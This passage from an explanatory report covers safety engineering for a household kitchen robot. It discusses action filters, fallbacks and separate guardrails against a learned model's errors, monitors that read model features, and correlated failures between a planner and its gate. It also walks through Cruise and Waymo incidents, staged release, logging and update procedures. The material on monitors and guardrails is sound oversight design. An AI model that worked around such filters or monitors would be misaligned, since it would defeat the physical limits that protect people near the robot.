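Gupta's filter, SafeContract, is simpler. It clips each command to a permitted range and speed, then applies the range limit again because the speed correction can push a command back outside it. The limits come from demonstrations, since a common hand-picked speed limit would have clipped many of the experts' own movements. With the filter, success fell from 58% to 57% for Diffusion Policy, from 56.5% to 54.5% for VQ-BeT and from 62% to 56% for ACT. None of these differences was statistically significant, but with only 50 ACT rollouts in each condition, a real loss of six points could easily go undetected.

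A filter can enforce only what its sensors and model represent. Suppose the robot slowly carries a cup of boiling water past a child 35 centimetres away and tilts the cup. The filter would allow this because every speed and distance is within its limit. The builders could forbid tilting any cup, but then the robot couldn't empty cold tea into the sink. The filter would also enforce the wrong distance if the person detector mistook the child's hand for part of the table.

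### Why stopping can be dangerous

A factory arm can usually stop and lock its brakes safely, because a fence keeps people away and a fixed base keeps the arm upright. In a home, a robot that stops moving can leave a hazard in place or create a new one.

| Situation | What can go wrong if the robot freezes | A better fallback |
|---|---|---|
| The arm holds a hot pan or a full glass | The pan stays within reach, or the glass falls if the gripper loses power | Keep gripping and lower it onto a clear surface |
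| The robot balances on two legs | It falls on someone if the motors lose power | Keep the balance controller running and crouch |
| The base is standing in a doorway | It blocks the way out during a fire | Roll aside, and allow an adult to push it by hand |
| The arm has pinned a hand against the table | It keeps pressing | Release the force and back away |

The fallback shouldn't depend on the policy that has just failed. If a cloth covers the cameras, the robot can't find a clear surface to set its load on, but it can sound an alarm and use its joint sensors to hold the load level. Retracing its last movement may also work, unless someone has moved into that path.

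Timing limits what each safeguard can do. A monitor that reads π0.7's features gets new ones only when the model produces a new chunk. In the half second that can pass between chunks, an arm moving at half a metre per second can cover 25 centimetres. Preventing sudden contact therefore requires a filter that checks every command.

False alarms also trigger the fallback, so its own risks matter. In the example with 67 alarms per 1,000 rollouts, suppose one in ten of the detected failures would have broken a dish, and the fallback prevents all of these breakages. Suppose also that the fallback itself breaks a dish once in every 20 uses. Using the monitor then prevents 1.8 breakages per 1,000 rollouts but causes about 3.4. The builders should test the fallback as thoroughly as the policy, starting from many points in the task. These tests have the same limits as tests of the policy in proving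 that failures are rare.

### Separate guardrails or built-in judgement

Roboticists disagree about where a robot's safety checks should sit. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue for guardrails outside the learned model. One layer assesses risk, a decision gate rejects unsafe plans, and an action gate limits the commands that reach the motors. No command can bypass these guardrails. They share no parameters or training objectives with the model, so engineers can check and update them separately. The paper also argues that a model can't be the final safeguard against its own errors, because it may fail in unfamiliar conditions and its training data contains few catastrophes.

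The opposing view is that safety has to be part of the robot's intelligence because it depends so much on the situation. Handing over a knife is helpful if an adult is chopping onions but reckless if a toddler is asking for it. A separate safety module would need to understand the scene as well as the robot does, and could then make the same mistakes. Developers who favour this view train models with human feedback or written principles. Kim and colleagues accept that such training improves typical behaviour, but object that nothing stops the motors when the training fails.

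The evidence supports using a separate filter to enforce limits that a sensor can measure. Even the best model that Jindal and colleagues tested often broke stated physical limits, but a filter with the right measurements can block a forbidden movement regardless of the model's output.

The case for a separate decision gate is weaker. Kim and colleagues point out that physical filters can't identify what makes a knife handoff dangerous, so their gate may rely on a language model. They acknowledge that two such models can share training data and fail together. Suppose the planner proposes a dangerous step in 1% of clearings and the gate misses 10% of those steps. If the errors are independent, 0.1% of clearings go ahead with a dangerous step. If the gate shares the planner's blind spot in half of the dangerous cases and misses 10% of the rest, the figure is 0.55%. In the simulated kitchens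 of Torres-Fonseca and colleagues, one planner fixed more hazards overall with a separate judge, but fewer fire hazards.

Independence from the model can also make a monitor less effective. Kim and colleagues want monitors to avoid the model's internal features unless the model deliberately exposes them. In the comparison by Bhardwaj and colleagues, however, the best monitor on new tasks was SAFE, which depends on those features. FIPER came fairly close using only the proposed actions, so the loss may be modest. A sensible design would use the features for early warning but keep the final physical limits independent of them.

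Kim and colleagues offer examples rather than experiments, so their paper doesn't show that the full architecture prevents injuries. One example suggests how the two approaches could be combined. A robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A simple rule against hot objects near children would make the robot stop with the pan in the air. In their design, the monitor instead widens the required distance from 0.3 to 1 metre, and the action gate slows the arm and steers it to a more distant surface. If the robot can't keep that distance, it rejects the plan or asks a person.

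The robot needs learned judgement to recognise that the pan is hot and that a child is coming, and a filter to keep the distance. As with the planner's requests, the learned part should only be able to tighten the limits. The boiling water is still a hazard if the robot fails to recognise it. A thermal sensor near the gripper would replace that judgement with a measurement, so the filter could block the robot from tilting a hot cup but still allow it to pour away cold tea.

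## Operating the robot and responding to unforeseen events

The kitchen robot's builders have so far tested its monitor, filter and fallbacks only in scenes they arranged themselves. The first families should therefore get a robot limited to part of what it can do, with somebody nearby who can stop it.

### Releasing the robot in stages

A staged release starts with close supervision and a narrow domain, then relaxes both as evidence accumulates. This is an illustrative plan for a robot that runs twice a day:

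| Homes | What the robot may handle | Who can step in | Clearings before moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Plastic dishes, with no children in the room | A technician beside the robot | 600 (one month) |
| 100 | Glass and cool pans as well | An adult in the room | 12,000 (two months) |
| 1,000 | Everything in the specification | An adult at home, and a remote helper | 300,000 (five months) |
| 10,000 | The same | The same | Review continues |

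A robot that completes 600 clearings without a serious error could still have a serious error rate of one in 200, so the first month is only long enough to find common faults. The five months in 1,000 homes are long enough to check the limit on misplaced medicine, but not the limits on injuries.

A robot's failures can go unnoticed when a supervisor steps in before they cause harm. If a technician catches a knife as it slips from the gripper, the builders should still count it as a dangerous failure, because no technician will be there at the next stage of deployment.

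California has drafted a similar sequence for heavy driverless trucks. According to FreightWaves' *California's long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end*, a company would test with a safety driver, then without one, and cover at least a million miles in total before commercial use. A mileage threshold ensures that the trucks get time on the road, but not that they drive well, so the kitchen plan also needs limits on harms and on how often people step in.

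There is little public record of what happens after household robots are released. The record for self-driving cars is much better because their operators have to file reports with regulators.

### Cruise: a fallback that made an injury worse

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, pieced together the sequence from two investigations that Cruise had commissioned:

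| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 | The pedestrian crosses the car's lane. The car speeds up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, because a learned model predicts that she will be out of the way. |
| −2.9 | The other driver hits her in the next lane. |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead. Braking now would avoid her. |
| −0.25 | The car's software commands braking and steering. |
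| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph. |
| 1.78 | The car stops. |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, and drags her about 20 feet. |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect while the car is still moving. |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest after its wheels slip and the software slows it down. |

Without the wheel slip, the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the immediate cause of the dragging was that the collision detector misclassified the impact as a side collision and, as a fallback, commanded the car to pull over out of traffic. The company's engineering investigators found no failed component, although a map error also contributed to the movement. The car's body partly hid the woman from its laser sensors, but a side camera showed her legs throughout.

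Other explanations are less certain. Koopman infers, plausibly, that criticism of stalled robotaxis blocking traffic may have encouraged a design that moved off quickly. The public findings don't establish that more training data would have prevented the dragging. A simpler rule might have prevented it, because the software had already treated the obstacle as a possible person. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that the car could have waited for remote confirmation before moving, or carried a safety driver.

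Cruise updated the detector and reported that the new version would have kept the car where it was. It installed the update in its supervised test cars. Cruise had stopped operating by the time the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, closed its investigation (*ODI Resume*, 2025), so there is no known record of how the update performed in driverless service.

Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. If its 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, that would be between once every 15 weeks and once every three years. The chief executive called the crash an extremely rare event and kept the fleet running. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because, according to the state, Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash.

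The people around the system also failed. Remote staff could see and hear the crash, but Koopman found no sign that they called the emergency services, and a bystander did so instead. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes a different response to a collision in Santa Monica in January 2026. A Waymo car hit a child who ran out between vehicles, then stopped in its lane. A remote assistant called 911 and only later directed the car to the kerb. The child had minor injuries. The two collisions are too different to compare outcomes, but the second response followed the order that Koopman recommends.

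### Waymo and school buses: an update that broke working behaviour

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals, and stay stopped. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped for buses and then drove on while the stop arm was still out.

Waymo explained the cause in its NHTSA filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. On 20 August the company released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. The new predictions sometimes led the software to classify a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction, so the car drove on to clear the way.

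The older feature had not caused this behaviour before. A test of the new predictor alone might have shown better predictions even as the car as a whole became more dangerous.

Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September and recorded the first known case of the fault on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo corrected all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first case. Two rules had conflicted, one to stay stopped for a bus and the other to get out of the way, and the correction gave priority to the first. The fault caused no collisions.

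Austin's school district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, including some after the update, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had been adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents came after Waymo said every car had the fix.

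This doesn't prove that the original fault came back, because the same violation can have a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US transport accident investigator, describes one such case. On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Nobody has yet established why the agent gave the wrong answer.

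Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires somebody to catch the violation.

The school district had proposed a faster remedy, asking Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that, by the district's account, Waymo refused. The company argued that its cars were already safer around school buses than human drivers, and five other vehicles did pass the same bus on 12 January. But comparing the two fairly requires the number of violations per encounter for each. Narrowing the hours would have cost Waymo business but removed most of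 its cars' exposure to school buses while engineers worked on the fault.

### Waymo and closed freeway lanes: a repair that did not last

In April and May 2026, Waymo cars drove into closed work zones on freeways in Arizona and California. The company paused freeway rides and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, 2026), then resumed the rides in July (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026).

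On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. California's motor vehicle department banned driverless freeway operation on 11 November, and Waymo stopped freeway rides in its other markets too.

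The earlier corrections didn't stop the cars from entering work zones, and the public accounts don't establish whether the cars failed for the same reason each time. They may have missed the cones, relied on an outdated map or followed a bad rule about when to change lanes. Waymo filed a new recall for closed lanes on 19 November. It was still working on the remedy the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026).

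Three cars in one closure also suggest how shared software can cause the same error in many machines. If an update makes the kitchen robot mistake a common brand of pill box for food packaging, the same mistake may happen in every home that buys the brand.

Waymo continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, which amounts to going back a stage. To return to driverless operation in California, it must show that its cars can detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

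### Remote help and assisted success

In the school bus case, the remote agent advised the car, which did the driving. With household robots, remote help can mean full teleoperation. The Los Angeles Times reports that in 2026 a San Francisco cleaning service called Gatsby used a humanoid robot, controlled by a person in Mexico, to clean an American home. Ulrik Hansen, a co-founder of Encord, expects people to keep taking over when robots get things wrong, and his company plans its own teleoperation centre.

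Neither company gives an intervention rate in that report, so outsiders can't tell how much of the work such robots could do alone. Human help can make a very large difference, as it reportedly did when people coached π0.7 through using an air fryer.

Suppose the kitchen robot finishes 95 of 100 clearing tasks, but a helper steps in during 30 of those 95, so the robot finishes only 65 on its own. Ando wants developers to report the intervention rate, the time spent on teleoperation, and the effort a helper needs to understand each situation. Counting interventions isn't enough, because a robot that asks for ten seconds of advice is closer to autonomy than one that needs somebody to move its arms for ten minutes.

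Help costs more when many homes need it at once, because the company needs more helpers. If 10,000 homes clear the table within the same two hours, and 10% of clearings need three minutes of help, about 25 helpers will be busy on average. If a faulty update raises the share to 50%, that number rises to about 125. A power cut could produce the requests almost all at once. CBS News mentions that robotaxis shut down during a power cut in San Francisco, and a stopped car can block the road. The kitchen robot must therefore stay safe when no helper answers.

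The robot must also tolerate a wrong answer. If it asks whether a packet contains medicine and a hurried helper says no, it could still put the packet on a high shelf instead of in the bin. If the helper was wrong, the family can then retrieve the medicine in about a minute. Helpers should never be able to relax the safety filter's limits.

### Recording enough to find the cause

After an incident, investigators need to know what the robot sensed, what each part of the system decided and which versions were running. Ando recommends logging near misses, interventions, maintenance and faults introduced by updates as well as failures. *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics*, also by Ando, proposes giving every planned action an identifier that links to the model version, the site and the relevant log. Neither paper reports a trial of its proposals, but the Cruise and Waymo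 investigations depended on the records these papers describe.

The kitchen robot should record both the commands its policy outputs and the commands the filter lets through. If the filter slows the arm near a child every evening, the builders can use this record to identify the problem even though no accident has happened.

To protect privacy, operators may decide to keep video only when an alarm sounds, but they would then lose the video of failures that the monitor missed. With the family's consent, they could also keep video of a random 1% of clearings in which no alarm sounds.

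Suppose the robot throws away a pill box. Its last movement looks the same whatever the cause, but the repair differs:

| What the log shows | Cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The builders had defined medicine as "the blue case", and this box was white | Specification | Widen the definition, then add recordings and tests for it |
| The family had changed cases, but the prompt still described the old one | Context | Correct the prompt and check it regularly |
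| The planner said to leave the box, and the arm took it anyway | Probably training data | Record similar scenes with different instructions and retrain |
| An alarm cancelled the movement, and the arm released the box above the bin | Fallback | Change the fallback and test it from more positions |
| The planner and arm were right, but a worn gripper let go | Hardware | Replace the part and inspect others of the same age |

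The third row includes the word "probably" because a weak response to an instruction can also come from the model's design. The builders can test their explanation by restoring the scene and changing only the suspected cause. If the robot still throws the box away after they correct the prompt, the old prompt wasn't the whole explanation.

### When to withdraw the robot

The builders should write the conditions for withdrawing robots from service before release, when nobody has a damaged reputation to defend. A worn gripper justifies stopping one robot, while a fault in shared software may justify stopping every robot that runs it. An injury should be treated as the result of a shared fault until investigators know the cause.

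For less serious harms, the builders should set a number of cases that triggers a response. At the tolerable rate of one misplaced medicine in 100,000 clearings, 10,000 homes would produce an average of 1.4 cases a week, and five or more would occur in only about 1.4% of weeks. If five occur in a week, the builders could bar the robot from any table with medicine on it until they have examined the cases.

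Restricting the robot's domain is often better than shutting it down completely. For example, the robot can keep loading plastic plates while its builders investigate a problem with knives, provided it can reliably tell when knives are present. If the fault is in how it recognises knives, the restriction won't work and the robot has to stop.

### What field data can repair and what it can break

Developers hope to improve robots with data generated during deployment. Deepak Pathak, chief executive of the robotics company Skild, described this to Understanding AI as a chicken-and-egg problem, because a robot has to do useful work before its deployment can produce good data.

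Field data is most useful for filling gaps in the training data. If the robot keeps missing the handle of one family's dishwasher, a few dozen corrected attempts may solve the problem. The corrections matter because a recording of a failure doesn't contain the right action. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports that Waymo and the Austin school district met to collect data on bus lights in various patterns and conditions.

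Retraining can't add a missing sensor or determine which of two rules should take priority. It can also damage skills that nobody meant to change, because the robot's skills all depend on the same network weights.

Adding recordings from customers' homes also changes the balance of the training data. The kitchen plan contains 10,880 recordings, of which 1,280, or 11.8%, show dangerous situations. If the builders add 20,000 recordings of ordinary clearing and sample all recordings equally, that share falls to 4.1%. The robot then spends a smaller share of its training on situations such as stopping for a child's hand. Sampling the dangerous recordings more often restores the proportion but doesn't make them more varied.

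Field data is also a biased sample. If the robot stops whenever it detects a knife, its logs will contain hardly any examples of handling one. Families may move awkward objects out of its way before they switch it on, so the recorded tables will be easier for it than tables nobody has prepared.

### A procedure for updates

The builders should put every change to the policy, prompt, planner, map or monitor through the same steps:

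1. Write down what changed and what should improve. Change one component at a time where possible.
2. Run a fixed set of regression tests, which check that old abilities still work. Include every skill, every listed hazard and every past incident.
3. Run the old and new versions of the whole system in matched scenes, and examine each scene where the new one does worse.
4. Release the update to a small group of homes, with the old version ready to reinstall.
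5. Widen the release only after the robot has met enough of the relevant conditions.
6. Roll back if a harm or intervention rate passes a limit set in advance.

In step 3, an average success rate can hide a regression. Suppose that, of 1,000 scenes, the new version fixes 40 and breaks 10, so the success rate rises by three percentage points. If the robot no longer stops for a child in two of those ten, the builders should reject the new version. They also need some fresh test scenes, as they do after any retraining on test failures.

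Waymo's school bus correction shows why step 1 matters. The release also included other changes to how the vehicles behave around buses. Including them may have been sensible in an emergency, but it makes the effect of each change harder to work out.

Gradual release limits the number of people exposed to a new fault, but the fault can easily go unnoticed. In 100 homes, the robot does 1,400 clearings a week. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 clearings has a 75% chance of appearing that week. If the fault instead occurs once in 1,000 encounters with a child, and one clearing in ten involves such an encounter, the chance falls to 13%. The builders should therefore count encounters with children, glass and medicine as well as days.

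Rollback works only if the builders have kept the old policy together with the prompt, monitor thresholds and filter settings it ran with, because an old policy with a new monitor is an untested combination. Rolling back also restores the faults that the update fixed, so it is sometimes safer to stop using the robot for the affected task until a corrected version is ready.

### People change their behaviour around the robot

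At the limits in the illustrative specification, the arm injures someone once in 10 million clearings, provided a child comes within reach in only one clearing out of ten. If the child discovers that the arm stops when she reaches towards it, and makes a game of this at every other clearing, the injury rate rises to one in 2 million clearings, although the robot works exactly as before.

Adults adapt as well. After a hundred quiet evenings, a parent who was supposed to watch may start answering emails in another room. Ando cites research which found that automation often replaces continuous control with rare and mentally demanding interventions. Somebody who hasn't touched the controls for three months may have two seconds to understand what the arm is doing. Asking families to practise stopping the robot would help, but it can't keep them attentive every night.

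People may also copy what the robot does. On 12 January the car behind the Waymo followed it past the school bus. That driver might have gone anyway, as others did, but a child who regularly sees the robot reach across a hot pan could reasonably decide that this is fine.

The builders therefore need to keep measuring exposure after release. Near misses can increase while the injury count stays stable, and evidence from a family's first month with the robot may not hold in the second year.

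### Hazards that nobody listed

According to Koopman, Cruise staff used phrases such as "insane hypothetical" about tracking the pedestrian through the first collision. Although the whole sequence seemed absurd, each step was ordinary enough. A person crossed against the signal, a driver failed to stop, and the injured person ended up in the next lane.

One of Waymo's November recalls has a similar origin. A car was following a police officer's directions at an intersection when something briefly hid the officer from view, and a collision followed. A careful list of hazards would include both officers directing traffic and blocked views, but its writers might never have considered the two happening at once.

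Testers can generate unusual combinations of events, but they can't run them all. Some protections work even when nobody predicted the events. A light, padded arm does less harm in any collision, and a robot that has touched something unexpected can hold still, if that is safe, until a person has looked. Families also need an easy way to report behaviour that only seems odd. For example, a robot repeatedly putting cups on the stairs may not fit any category on an incident form, but the builders should hear about it before somebody trips.
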